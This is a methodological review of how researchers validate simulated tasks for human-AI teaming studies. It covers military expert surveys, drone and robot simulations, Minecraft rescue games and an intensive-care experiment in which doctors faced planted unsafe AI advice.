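The 12 employees were not especially kind about their company's project. They doubted the research plan's assumption that AI agents would eventually work as peers of humans. Their similarity to one another is a greater risk than leniency toward the project. McCarthy and colleagues describe them as senior, and several of their answers refer to the navy. Infantry soldiers or young drone operators might have asked for different features and been more or less comfortable with AI. The 12 may also have discussed these subjects with one another for years, which would make their answers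 fewer than 12 independent opinions.

### The content validity ratio

To turn such answers into a test of content validity, researchers first need requirements that somebody can check. "Time pressure" is too vague, but anyone can check whether the team has to choose a course of action before a deadline. Experts, preferably ones who did not suggest the requirements, then judge whether each is essential. The content validity ratio summarises their judgments:

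CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2),

where N is the number of experts and n is the number who call the feature essential. The ratio is 1 if all of them do, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do. With nine of 12, it is (9 − 6) / 6 = 0.50.

Whether 0.50 is high enough depends on the size of the panel. If all 12 experts answered by tossing a coin, nine or more would call the feature essential about 7% of the time, and ten or more about 2% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, a panel of 12 needs at least ten votes, a ratio of 0.67. A panel of five would have to be unanimous. A panel of 40 would need only 26 votes, a ratio of 0.30, even though more than a third of its members would not consider the feature essential.

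McCarthy and colleagues did not calculate this ratio, and they asked whether experts agreed with a feature, which is a weaker question than whether it is essential. To show how much the question matters, the table gives two ratios calculated from their data, the first counting everyone who agreed and the second only those who strongly agreed.

| Proposed feature | Agreed or strongly agreed | Ratio | Strongly agreed | Ratio |
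|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI teammates report progress and changes | 12 | 1.00 | 8 | 0.33 |
| Task requires JADC2-like coordination | 12 | 1.00 | 6 | 0.00 |
| Teammates can speak to each other | 11 | 0.83 | 7 | 0.17 |
| AI teammates can do everything their role normally involves | 9 | 0.50 | 5 | −0.17 |
| Researchers can adjust uncertainty | 7 | 0.17 | 4 | −0.33 |
| Humans and AI agents have interchangeable roles | 2 | −0.67 | 1 | −0.83 |

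Three of these features pass the threshold of 0.67 by the first count, and none pass by the second. A researcher who converts ordinary agreement ratings into content validity ratios can therefore largely determine the result by choosing which ratings count as "essential".

Coin tossing is also an easy standard to beat, because people tend to agree with most items on a list of sensible proposals. At least eight of the 12 experts agreed with each of ten of the 11 proposed features of AI teammates. They rejected only interchangeable roles, and that rejection is more informative than their agreement with the rest.

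The ratio has other limits. It covers only the features on the list, so a task could score 1.00 on every item and still lack something that nobody thought to include. It weights every vote equally, although one expert who knows that the law forbids an arrangement should count for more than 11 who have never considered the matter. It also applies to the plan for a task, and a feature that everyone calls essential can still turn out badly in the finished version. For example, the triage simulation for health professionals included explanations from the AI, but participants had no time to read them.

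### Looking for a task that already existed

Several of the researchers advised Sonalysts not to build a new task, because suitable ones already existed. This surprised the company, which had noticed that every research group in the field seemed to use a different task. McCarthy and colleagues thought a more comprehensive shared environment would make studies easier to replicate. If two groups get different results from different tasks, they can't tell whether the cause is the people, the AI or the task.

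In the third report of the series, Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023) looked for a suitable environment. They grouped 289 survey entries into more than a hundred categories, dropped every category with fewer than three entries, and merged the rest into 23 features under eight headings. This made the list manageable, but it treated rarely mentioned features as unimportant, so a requirement that only one expert knew about could easily be lost.

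They considered 16 environments, six developed for research and ten based on games. Only one of the six research environments was worth scoring. Developers had abandoned two, the code for another was not public, and two older ones were hard to obtain and not meant for human-AI teams. Research environments apparently tend to be abandoned when the projects that fund them end, which may be one reason no shared one had emerged by 2023. The comparison ended with five candidates rather than one. The review of simulations that Verhagen and his co-authors cited in 2025 found that most had been used only once or twice, which suggests that the field had not settled on one by then either.

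The remaining research environment was Blocks World for Teams, in which humans and software agents search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. Each player sees only the room they are in, so it helps to tell the others what is there. The game looks like teamwork, so it would probably do well on face validity. But a player could probably finish the task alone, only more slowly, so the original version doesn't strictly require the interdependence that both surveys asked for.

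#### Checking interdependence

Asiala and colleagues describe a way to check this requirement, based on earlier research about how work flows through a team:

- Pooled: each person works separately and the team adds up the results, as in a call centre.
- Sequential: each person passes work on to the next, as on an assembly line.
- Reciprocal: work goes back and forth between neighbours.
- Intensive: everyone may need to exchange information with everyone else to solve the problem.

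A team of military researchers turned these patterns into diagrams and asked participants which one matched their task. They also asked how much a person needed the rest of the team to do each part well. Participants gave higher ratings on both scales to tasks designed to require more interdependence. This resembles a known-groups comparison, except that it compares tasks that should differ instead of people. Their ratings are better evidence of content validity than asking experts beforehand whether interdependence is important, because the participants have done the task.

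One of the abandoned environments, MazeWorld, had a promising design process. Its developers chose which aspects of teamwork to study, then decided which behaviour would reveal each one, and only then designed a game that required that behaviour. Researchers who choose an attractive game first may find that it never produces the behaviour they want to measure.

#### Matching the task to the research question

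The best environment depends on the study. Asiala and colleagues classify environments by how much team members depend on each other, how sophisticated the AI agents can be, and how closely the task resembles the work the findings should apply to. A study of what makes people trust an AI teammate may need high interdependence and sophisticated agents but only moderate resemblance to military work. An evaluation of a particular system for a particular unit may need all three to be high.

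Sonalysts decided that resemblance was the least important of the three for its own research on training, although it wanted high psychological fidelity. This fits what the military experts said about capture the flag. Capture the flag would be a poor choice for studying responsibility for lethal force, since a player who loses a paintball match bears no comparable responsibility.

Practical limits can also determine which questions researchers can answer with a task. One group used the commercial cooking game *Overcooked! 2*, in which players prepare meals under severe time pressure and depend on each other more as the levels progress. The game did not support AI agents, so a person played the agent's part. Researchers can use such a study to learn how people treat a teammate they believe to be an AI, but not how people cope with a real AI's mistakes, unless the person playing the agent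 knows what those mistakes would be.

### Eight soldiers and a robot

The environments that Sonalysts compared are mainly for measuring what teams do, but researchers can also build a simulation to help professionals form an opinion. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes such a project by TNO, the Dutch research organisation whose researchers had also developed the triage simulation.

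Eight soldiers walked through a virtual-reality mission on a treadmill, accompanied by a dog-shaped robot with cameras, heat sensors and microphones but no weapons. In the story, an explosion has damaged a block of flats in the fictional country of Maresland, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or a terrorist attack. One team searches for victims while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. The researchers were interested in situations where the robot is in view, out of sight, searching a house, helping with triage or cut off from communication.

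The simulation was meant to give the soldiers a sense of what working with such a robot would be like, as preparation for a workshop on values a week later, and to collect early feedback on whether they felt in control. The researchers gave the robot no ability to reason about moral questions, so that dilemmas would be obvious to the soldiers. That makes sense for starting a discussion, but it means the mission can't show how often such dilemmas would arise with a real robot.

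Several soldiers said human control was important but should not mean approving everything the robot did, because that would be too much work. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. In response, the researchers added a requirement that the next version limit how much the team has to communicate.

These two complaints conflict to some extent, since a soldier who wants to know what an unseen robot is doing needs more messages from it. A questionnaire with separate items about control and workload might have recorded both wishes without revealing the conflict. The treadmill's contribution is less clear. A soldier could have predicted the extra work from a written description, but losing sight of the robot is probably easier to appreciate after it happens. The researchers had no comparison group. Giving half the soldiers a written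 version of the same mission would have shown whether immersion revealed anything new.

The soldiers' opinions can help improve the design, but they do not show how well soldiers would control such a robot. To measure this, the researchers would have needed to record, for example, how often a soldier noticed the robot was about to do something wrong and stopped it in time. The researchers also had not yet chosen a team design pattern, so the comments cannot be used to favour one division of tasks over another.

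### Can soldiers judge AI teammates they have never used?

Both projects depended on professionals' opinions of technology that did not exist. The Dutch researchers gave their robot the abilities they expected robots to have in about eight years. Sonalysts asked about AI teammates in general, and its experts could draw on experience with tools such as map apps, lane-departure warnings and phone voice assistants.

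There are good reasons to doubt such opinions. People who know only simple automation may expect future systems to fail in the same ways. One expert thought that an AI teammate able to follow a changing situation and act on its own initiative was "pretty far out there", and a judgment like that from early 2023 can go out of date quickly. In virtual reality, the soldiers could react only to the robot the researchers had imagined. If the researchers guessed wrong about its abilities, the soldiers' views may be about a robot that nobody will build. Sonalysts decided against a follow-up event with its military experts because too little was known about JADC2 for them to reach a consensus.

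The best reply is that soldiers don't need to predict the technology, because they are judging what the work requires of any teammate. An officer knows that radios fail, that orders change and that somebody must be accountable for a shot, whether the teammate is a human or a machine. The survey offers some support. Of the 12 experts, nine agreed that an AI teammate must be able to do everything its role normally involves, and eight rejected interchangeable roles, so at least five held both views. Those five apparently thought that some roles should stay with humans even if a machine could perform them. That is an opinion about authority, and more experience with AI would not necessarily change it.

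This reply is weaker where AI changes the work itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention defence against hypersonic missiles, which may happen too fast for a human to control directly. An officer who insists on approving every shot may be describing a job that no longer exists in that form. The officer could still reasonably believe that nobody should use such a system, but that is a moral position, which knowledge of how command works today does not settle.

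Soldiers' advice is less reliable when they predict their own reactions. To reduce soldiers' workload, van Diggelen and colleagues suggest more control in advance. For example, before a surveillance drone takes off, a commander could forbid it to fly low over civilians. Soldiers might well approve of this in an interview, but none of the health professionals in the triage study felt that instructing an autonomous agent in advance made up for being unable to intervene. Soldiers may react differently, but researchers can find out only by letting them use such a system.

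To test how far soldiers' judgment extends, researchers could ask them beforehand when they would overrule the robot, then compare their answers with what they do in the simulation. Researchers could also run the mission with a less capable and a more capable robot. If the soldiers make the same demands of both, those demands probably don't depend on what the researchers assumed about AI eight years ahead.

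## Remote vehicle control and the simulated AI teammate

Researchers can start from an existing job instead of asking professionals to imagine a future one. In the late 1990s, the psychologist Nancy Cooke and her team built a simulated task from the work of the ground crews who operated the Predator, an American military drone. As Cooke, DeJoode and colleagues (2004) explain in *The Role of Individual and Team Cognition in Uninhabited Air Vehicle Command-and-Control*, three people share the task. The pilot controls the drone's speed, heading and altitude, the photographer adjusts the camera and takes the pictures, and the navigator plans a route within various restrictions. In each 40-minute mission, they try to get good photographs of as many targets as possible. The researchers later gave the pilot's job to an AI so they could compare it with a human in the same role.

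### What the simulation kept and dropped

Cognitive task analysis means observing and questioning practitioners to find out which decisions their work requires and what information they use to make them. An ordinary list of a pilot's duties might include "set the altitude". A cognitive task analysis would add that the pilot needs the height limits near the next target from the navigator and the height that suits the camera from the photographer.

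Cooke and colleagues used an existing analysis of Predator ground control at Indian Springs, Nevada. Because they wanted to study teamwork, they kept the features that make the three operators depend on each other: separate roles, information that only partly overlaps, and plans that have to change during the flight. They also kept the headsets, because Predator operators use them to talk even when sitting side by side, so face-to-face conversation would have been less realistic.

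The researchers replaced the Predator's control panel with a simpler one they designed. Participants can learn their individual jobs in about an hour and a half, much less time than the real controls require, so students can take part. The researchers can also change the route, add noise to a radio channel and record everything the team does, which is often difficult in a simulator that copies the real equipment.

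The researchers say their simulation is faithful to the task but not to the equipment, in reply to critics who call such simulations low-fidelity. The difference in equipment would be a problem in a study of errors caused by a badly placed switch, but less of one in a study of how a crew changes its plans. Other researchers built quite different simulations of the same drone to study the skills of individual operators.

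Cooke's team acknowledges that this defence depends on the analysis being right. If the analysts missed an important part of the job, or the designers misunderstood it, the simulation would accurately reproduce the wrong task. The team also had drone experts judge the simulation's face validity, with favourable results. But a 40-minute mission can look right to an expert and still leave out, for example, how a long uneventful shift affects a crew's attention.

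### An AI in the pilot's seat

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the artificial pilot, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory built with ACT-R, software for modelling human memory, vision and action. The pilot had 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and could read typed messages that contained spelling mistakes.

The simulated AI teammate handled text better than speech, so the researchers replaced the headsets with text chat. They also argued that military command increasingly uses chat. But the change removed a feature they had deliberately copied from Predator crews.

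They checked the effect of this change with 20 all-human teams, half of which talked while the other half typed. A good photograph requires three exchanges: the navigator gives the pilot information about the target, the pilot and photographer negotiate speed and altitude, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. The researchers score the timing as

κ = (F − I) / (F − N),

where I, N and F are the times of the information, the negotiation and the feedback. If these happen at 0, 60 and 100 seconds, κ is 100 / 40 = 2.5. If the pilot and photographer negotiate before the information arrives, κ is below 1.

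Typing produced lower values of κ, and messages went unopened for 10.5 seconds on average. The talking teams scored higher in every mission, but the difference was not significant. Ten teams of each kind are too few to rule out a moderate loss of performance from typing. Cooke and colleagues say only that the typing teams coordinated differently, not worse.

#### A human pilot presented as a computer

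In another experiment with 20 teams, an ordinary participant played the pilot from a separate room. The researchers told the navigator and photographer in half the teams that the pilot was a computer, and told those in the other half that the pilot was a person somewhere else. This is a version of the Wizard of Oz method in which the hidden person is a beginner without a script.

The two sets of teams had almost the same average scores, 256 and 259 out of a possible 1,000. Participants who had been told that the pilot was a computer rated it as a better teammate and were more eager to work with it again. (The printed questionnaire labels both ends of the scale "strongly agree", which may be a misprint.) Members of the "computer" teams made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the other teams. The researchers interpret this as a need to control automation, but the overall difference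 was not significant (p = .45).

It is unclear how many participants believed the story. Afterwards, 90% of the navigators and photographers in the "computer" teams said yes when asked whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human. The researchers consider the question leading, and they point out that the story affected some of the results. Both points are reasonable, but if most participants saw through the story during the missions, the equal scores are weak evidence about how people work with an AI. A neutral question after each mission, such as "What can you tell me about the pilot?", would have been more informative.

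#### The working pilot

The researchers then tested the real artificial pilot in ten teams. Ten other teams had a beginner as the pilot, and another ten had a trained experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. Each team flew five missions.

| Pilot | Average team score | Change over the missions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained experimenter | 398 | Improved |
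| Artificial pilot | 293 | Got worse |
| Beginner | 249 | No significant change |

With ten teams in each group, the results don't establish that the artificial pilot's teams were as good as the beginners' teams, though Cooke and colleagues summarise them as equal because the difference between 293 and 249 was not significant. The artificial pilot's individual score was worse than the beginners'. Its teams also tended to ask for information instead of volunteering it, whereas human teams in the earlier experiment had learned to volunteer more over time.

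The artificial pilot had done much better in preliminary tests. It averaged 889 points over 120 runs with simple software agents in the other two roles, compared with 767 for human pilots. Those runs showed that it could fly the drone, but they were poor evidence of how it would do with human teammates, whose messages are harder to predict in content and timing.

The researchers had to give participants a template for messages to the artificial pilot, because it did not understand the full range of ordinary language. This was a sensible way to study coordination without first spending years improving the pilot's language ability. But it also removed many of the misunderstandings that a crew would otherwise have had with this pilot, so the results describe teamwork between an AI and people who have learned to write messages it can understand.

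### Three ways to supply the AI

These experiments illustrate the choice between scripting an AI teammate, having a hidden person play it, and using a working model. The rule-based agents in the triage studies were scripted, since the researchers chose every rule.

| | Repeatability | Realistic error | Participants' belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | High, as long as people do what the author expected | Only the errors that the author thought of | Easily lost when the agent ignores a reasonable question |
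| Hidden person | Lower, because people vary and get tired | Human errors, unless the person has instructions to imitate an AI | Fluent replies may help or may give the person away |
| Working model | The same rules apply each time, but different messages lead to different events | The system's own errors, at times nobody chose | No deception about who is replying |

A script suits studies of reliance because the researcher can give every participant the same wrong advice at the same moment. But the researcher also decides what a wrong answer looks like. If the planted errors are more obvious than a real system's, participants will catch too many of them, and the study will overstate how well people supervise AI.

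Researchers can study an AI that nobody has built by having a hidden person play its part, but the person may perform better than a real AI would. In the drone experiment, the scripted experimenter's teams scored about 100 points more than the artificial pilot's teams. If researchers had presented that experimenter as an AI, they might have concluded that people and AI already worked together very well. To avoid this, they would need to specify what the hidden person may know, how quickly to reply and which mistakes to make.

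A working model makes mistakes that no one would think to script. In four of the 50 missions with the artificial pilot, it stopped interacting even though its teammates were sending clear and timely messages. The researchers treated those scores as missing and estimated them statistically from the other data. This makes sense for measuring how well the pilot performs when it works. For a study of human control, though, those four missions might have been the most useful, because they could show how long a crew takes to notice that its AI has stopped responding and what the crew does next.

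#### From scripted agents to language models

None of these agents was a language model. A modern language model would probably not need a message template, and it would make different mistakes. The 2016 pilot failed visibly, by misunderstanding or falling silent. A language model might confidently and fluently give the wrong altitude, then give a different altitude when the navigator asks again.

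Some findings from scripted agents should still apply, especially those that depend mainly on the person's situation. A doctor who has no time to read an explanation will not read it, whether a rule or a language model produced it. Findings about how well people detect errors are less likely to apply, since they depend on what the errors look like. Teams with the artificial pilot tended to ask for information rather than volunteer it, which may also reflect that particular pilot more than how people work with AI.

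Researchers could run a language model through the task beforehand, collect its mistakes and show the same ones to every participant, which would make the errors both realistic and repeatable. But participants could not ask follow-up questions about a recorded answer, which may be how professionals would normally discover the mistake. To test whether this matters, a second group could work with the live model. If both groups reject about the same share of wrong answers, the recordings are probably good enough for studying how often professionals reject them. The researchers would also have to keep every message and report the exact version of the model, because a later version may make different mistakes.

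### Search and rescue in Minecraft

The drone simulation has screens and controls that resemble a workplace, but researchers have also built rescue tasks in Minecraft, a video game whose world is made of large coloured blocks. Corral, Tatapudi and colleagues (2021) describe one in *Building a Synthetic Task Environment to Support Artificial Social Intelligence Research*. They wanted to give AI agents many opportunities to infer what people know and intend, and eventually to step in and improve their teamwork. Such a task has to make people depend on each other in ways that an agent can observe, which matters much more than whether the rubble looks realistic.

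Champoux, Klinefelter and colleagues (2022) show how to create that dependence in *Human-system collaboration and communication methods in a synthetic test environment*, a presentation about another study with a Minecraft rescue task. Each of the three players has a different job:

- The medic saves victims, but one medical kit is enough for only a third of them.
- The rubble specialist clears blocked passages, but moves slowly and has a hammer that soon breaks.
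- The transporter moves quickly and can carry any number of victims, but cannot treat them.

Some of the dependencies are hard, meaning the team cannot finish a job without a particular player. If rubble blocks a room, the medic can't treat the victim inside until the specialist arrives. Others are soft, meaning cooperation only saves time. For example, the transporter can bring victims together so the medic walks less. The game is therefore a stricter test of teamwork than Blocks World for Teams, which one player could probably finish alone given enough time.

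The designers also included events that disrupt the team's plans. More rubble falls during the game and blocks corridors, or gas leaks appear at three of six possible places. Fixing a leak is worth as much as saving five victims, so the players have to decide whether to abandon the people they are already helping. The designers took these events from real search and rescue, but the relative value of leaks and victims is a rule of the game.

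The players also receive advice from an "AI", which is a set of pre-written rules about things like where victims are and how to use time. Champoux and colleagues studied whether people follow this advice more readily when they have asked for it. Four teams of three each played 36 games over six weeks, with advice given on request in one part of the study and unrequested in the other. With 144 games but only 12 players, the study is much better suited to measuring how the same people change over time than how different kinds of teams compare.

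The study measured compliance, meaning whether players did what the advice said within a certain time. A medic already walking to the east wing counts as complying with advice to go there, even without reading it. The study varied how the advice arrived but not whether it was correct, so it can't measure appropriate reliance. The researchers expected the advice to be more useful in the early games, so ignoring it in the thirtieth game may be good judgment.

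A rescue worker would probably give the blocky buildings a low rating for realism. This lack of realism would matter in a study of whether people can recognise an unstable wall, or of how responsible they feel for a trapped child, but it matters less in a study of whether a teammate passes on the location of a blocked room in time. Even there, players who know Minecraft well have an advantage unrelated to rescue work.

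### When gamers outperform engineers

Cooke's team had the same problem when it tried to validate the drone simulation with a known-groups comparison. If the simulation requires the teamwork of real drone operations, experienced crews should learn it faster than beginners. The researchers wanted Predator crews, but these were hard to recruit, particularly in 2003 because of the war in Iraq. They settled for five teams whose members had worked together on something else, and compared them with 69 earlier teams of student volunteers.

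| Team | Shared experience | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flight instructors | Had flown together in pairs and trained students | No clear advantage |
| Video gamers | Played the online shooting game *Counter-Strike* together for two to three hours a day | Well above the earlier teams |
| Drone engineers | Designed drones, and two of them flew test flights together | No clear advantage, and a very poor fourth mission |
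| Flight students | Had flown in formation three or four times | Well above the earlier teams |
| The laboratory's own experimenters | Ran studies with this simulation | Well above the earlier teams from the first mission |

Once they had learned the task, the three successful teams scored about 200 points more than typical teams, and observers rated their communication and coordination highly. Cooke and colleagues conclude that teams with expertise in command and control did very well, and that good interaction explains their success better than knowledge does. The gamers scored unusually low on knowledge of teamwork in the task but still flew very good missions, which supports the second conclusion.

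The first part is less convincing, because the researchers decided which experience was relevant after seeing the scores. Two of the engineers operated drones, so they should have been among the most likely to be experts. The researchers explain that the simulation looked misleadingly similar to the engineers' own work, so old habits got in the way. The engineers did report such difficulties. But the comparison can hardly count against the simulation if experienced people's success is taken as support for it and their failure is blamed on old habits.

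Cooke's team cites an earlier study that found a clearer result using a high-fidelity simulation of the Predator's ground station. Experienced Predator operators consistently outperformed other groups, including pilots trained on other aircraft, so general flying ability does not easily explain the difference. The study supports a conclusion about handling the aircraft, but not about teamwork.

If Predator crews did no better than students at a task meant to capture Predator teamwork, something would probably be wrong with the task or the score. An advantage for the crews would support construct validity, but skills unrelated to drones can produce the same advantage. *Counter-Strike* players are used to reading a screen while talking over a headset, sharing positions in a few words and staying calm when a plan fails. Some of this is real teamwork and some is familiarity with games, and researchers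 can't tell from a high score how much each contributed.

The experimenters' results show how misleading a difference in scores can be. In the easier missions, they gave perfect answers to a recurring question meant to measure awareness of the situation. But they knew from running the studies that these missions had nine targets and that a good team could photograph them all. Cooke's team rightly suspected that the experimenters had done well because of this knowledge.

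To separate professional skill from game skill, researchers can record how much participants play games and compare professionals with lay people who have similar gaming experience. They can train everyone to the same standard on the controls before the first mission, as Cooke's team did. They can also break up experienced gaming teams and form new ones from players who have never met. If the new teams do as well as teams that play together every day, the advantage is probably individual skill with games. If they do much worse, practice as a team matters.

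### Experience in supervising robots

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* by Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) compares operators with different levels of experience in a single-operator task. The 27 participants were staff and doctoral students at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University. The researchers classed 11 as novices, 11 as intermediate and five as experienced. Each participant watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could help it once per tunnel by marking a destination on the map.

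The robot's behaviour was a recording, so every participant saw exactly the same events up to the moment of helping, which gave the researchers excellent experimental control. The behaviour also had a realistic basis because the simulation used the same control software as CSIRO's real robots, although the researchers designed each tunnel to make the robot fail at a particular point. The drawback of using a recording was that the session in each tunnel ended as soon as the participant intervened. The researchers later continued the simulation to see how much new ground the robot would cover, but participants could not correct a poor decision or learn from it.

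Novices intervened earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stopped or came near a wall. More experienced participants gave it time to recover. The robot explored more ground after help from intermediate or experienced participants than after help from novices or with no help. Novices' help made no significant difference. In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help, because it had no serious trouble until late in the mission and few people noticed the mistake it then made.

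The area explored is better evidence than the timing of the intervention. The researchers measured timing against the point where the robot had been stuck for ten seconds, a threshold that one of the scenario's designers chose. An operator who foresaw the problem and acted earlier would look less expert by that measure. The area explored afterwards shows whether the intervention helped, even if someone judged it too early.

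The statistics make the differences look more certain than they are. Each of the 27 participants intervened four times, making 108 interventions. The tests of expertise use 96 degrees of freedom for error, which is about right for 108 separate people. A comparison of 27 people in three groups should have 24 degrees of freedom. One unusually patient expert therefore counts almost as much as four patient experts would, and the expert group has only five people.

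It is also unclear what kind of expertise the experienced participants had. After the sessions, Jiang and colleagues grouped participants by their self-reported experience with AI, robotics and similar simulations. The experienced group had used this simulator for between one and five years, some of them daily. They may have waited because they understood robots, or because they had seen this program recover without help before. Either would help them operate CSIRO's robots, but only the first would help much with a different robot. The researchers do not report whether participants played video games, many of which involve placing markers on a three-dimensional map.

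Confidence failed the same known-groups comparison, because using it as a measure of skill would have ranked the novices highest. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence in their interventions out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, the intermediate group 4.2, and experienced participants 6.8.

#### Two experts and real robots

Jiang and colleagues compare their findings with 16 physical missions that Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. Four were cave runs that the researchers analysed from recordings. The other 12 were an experiment at a CSIRO test site in Brisbane, where three or four robots had 30 minutes to find 16 objects, such as helmets, ropes and a mannequin representing a survivor.

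The experiment had two operators, each with about 100 hours of experience. In half of the runs they could direct the robots, and in the other half they could only confirm what the robots found. With an operator directing the robots, the teams found 90 of 96 objects, compared with 81 when the robots explored alone. They also covered about 11% more ground. The benefit varied between runs. In one pair of runs, the team with an operator found its fifteenth object 11.5 minutes sooner, while in another pair the robots alone found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner.

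The study compares robots directed by an operator with robots exploring on their own, so it provides no known-groups evidence about expertise. A beginner might have found 90 objects too, or might have got the robots stuck. The order of the runs also complicates the results, because each operator directed the robots first and then watched them explore the same course on their own. By then the operator knew the course and had less to do, which may be why confirming an object took 31 seconds on average instead of one minute and 41 seconds.

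Jiang and colleagues say the agreement between the two studies shows that their simulator captures the real-world variability of human performance. Both studies found that human intervention usually helps and sometimes doesn't, but this pattern is so broad that a much cruder simulator could have produced it. The outdoor operators also directed several robots for half an hour and could change their minds, whereas the simulator's users had one robot and one chance to help.

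A better test would have experts and beginners complete matching courses in the simulator and outdoors, with half of each group starting outdoors. If the experts' advantage is similar in both places, the simulator probably tests skills that matter with real robots. If their advantage is much larger in the simulator, part of their apparent expertise came from practice with the simulator.

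## Intensive care doctors given safe and unsafe AI advice

Drone and robot operators normally work at screens, but doctors also examine patients, read charts and talk to nurses. Researchers at Imperial College London put intensive care doctors in a mock ward, showed them advice that supposedly came from an AI system, and recorded whether they would stop dangerous advice from being followed. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyses the eye movements of the 19 doctors for whom the eye-tracking glasses worked. Both papers describe the same experiment, so they don't independently confirm each other.

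All the simulated patients had sepsis, in which a severe infection leads to organ failure. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can kill, and nobody knows the best dose for a given patient.

### The mock ward

The room contained a patient mannequin, a monitor with live readings and working alarms, a paper chart, a handover note and a 60-inch television for the AI's advice. The same member of the research team always played the nurse and gave only standard answers.

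The doctor examined the patient, prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour, and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague. The television then showed the AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, such as the predicted effect on the risk of death. The doctor could change the prescription. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

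Each doctor saw six patients. The first always came with safe advice, so that the doctor could get used to the room and build some trust in the AI. Two of the other five came with unsafe advice, at different points for different doctors. In one of those two cases, the nurse then followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about stopping it.

The AI was fictional, and the researchers wrote all its advice. They told the doctors that the system had succeeded in several tests on past data but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients.

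The ward had high physical fidelity, but the decision was less realistic. Intensive care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose. Festor's team replies that AI systems of this kind recommend doses, so doctors who use them will have to think in doses. The doctors also made only one decision per patient and never saw its effect, which limits functional fidelity. They had no other patients waiting and no time pressure.

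### What counted as unsafe

The researchers defined unsafe advice as extreme overdosing or underdosing, because there was no agreed correct dose by which to label advice simply right or wrong. This definition follows *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which uses expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards. These include giving almost no treatment to a patient with low blood pressure and giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure.

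In American hospital records, clinicians gave almost no treatment at 54% of the recorded time points when blood pressure was low, perhaps because some of those patients were otherwise fairly well. They gave the maximum vasopressor dose at only 2.5% of the points when it was high. As a planted error, advice to wait when blood pressure is low may therefore match what the doctor was about to do, while advice to give the maximum dose when it is high will stand out. One of the unsafe recommendations in the mock ward was conspicuous in this way, a large vasopressor increase for a patient with raised blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

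Three doctors on the research team designed the cases and tested them on specialists who did not take part in the experiment. These specialists agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. Festor and colleagues call the specialists an independent panel, but they belonged to Imperial's critical care research group. Doctors from another hospital would have been a stricter check, although they would probably also have agreed about advice this extreme.

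### What the doctors did

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). The log-odds version of d′ that Mohan's team used for injured patients gives ln(0.83 / 0.17) − ln(0.29 / 0.71), which is about 2.5. The more common version, based on the normal distribution, gives about 1.5. On either scale, the doctors were fairly good at telling the two kinds of advice apart, though they let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations through.

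The summary of the 2025 paper gives a more favourable comparison, 92% for unsafe advice against 29% for safe advice. Only the 92% includes doctors who asked for senior help without stopping the advice. Doctors asked for help 36% of the time after safe advice, so counting those requests would raise the 29% to somewhere between 36% and 65%.

Doctors who stopped safe advice were not necessarily making a mistake. Their own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely, and a dose can be safe without being the one a particular doctor would choose. The experiment is therefore a better measure of whether doctors reject dangerous advice than of whether they accept good advice.

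The researchers also calculated how far the advice moved each prescription:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose).

If a doctor first prescribes 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 500 and the doctor settles on 200, the doctor has moved 100 of the 400 ml towards the recommendation, so the influence is 0.25. This measure did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. However, vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, because the unsafe recommendations were further from the doctors' initial doses. A doctor can therefore refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose and still move their own prescription towards it. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have corrected the dose on a real ward.

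The nurse persuaded two of the 38 doctors, both junior, to accept unsafe advice that they had decided to reject. A colleague's opinion can therefore change a doctor's decision, but two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

#### Where they looked

Doctors fixed their eyes on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 when it was safe. They did not look noticeably more at the explanations, or return to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. Recording only the doctors' doses would not have shown this. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* makes the same point about medical images, where a person's final decision doesn't reveal whether they went back to the original evidence.

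The experiment can't show whether doctors would pay more attention to an explanation written for the unsafe dose, because each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. More fixations may also reflect more time. In half the unsafe cases the nurse argued with the doctor afterwards, and it is unclear from the papers whether the counts include that conversation.

The glasses also failed mostly on senior doctors. About 15 of the 19 doctors without eye-tracking data were senior, compared with six of the 19 with it, so the eye-tracking results mainly describe junior doctors. A split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, though Festor's team sees no evidence of bias in whose data were lost.

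### Six patients in an hour or sixteen in 45 minutes

The same group had already studied doctors making this decision on a laptop. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) used recommendations from the AI Clinician, a real system trained on the records of 17,083 patients.

| | Laptop | Mock ward |
|---|---|---|
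| Doctors | 86 | 38 |
| Patients per doctor | 16, including four for practice | 6 |
| Session | About 45 minutes | About 60 minutes |
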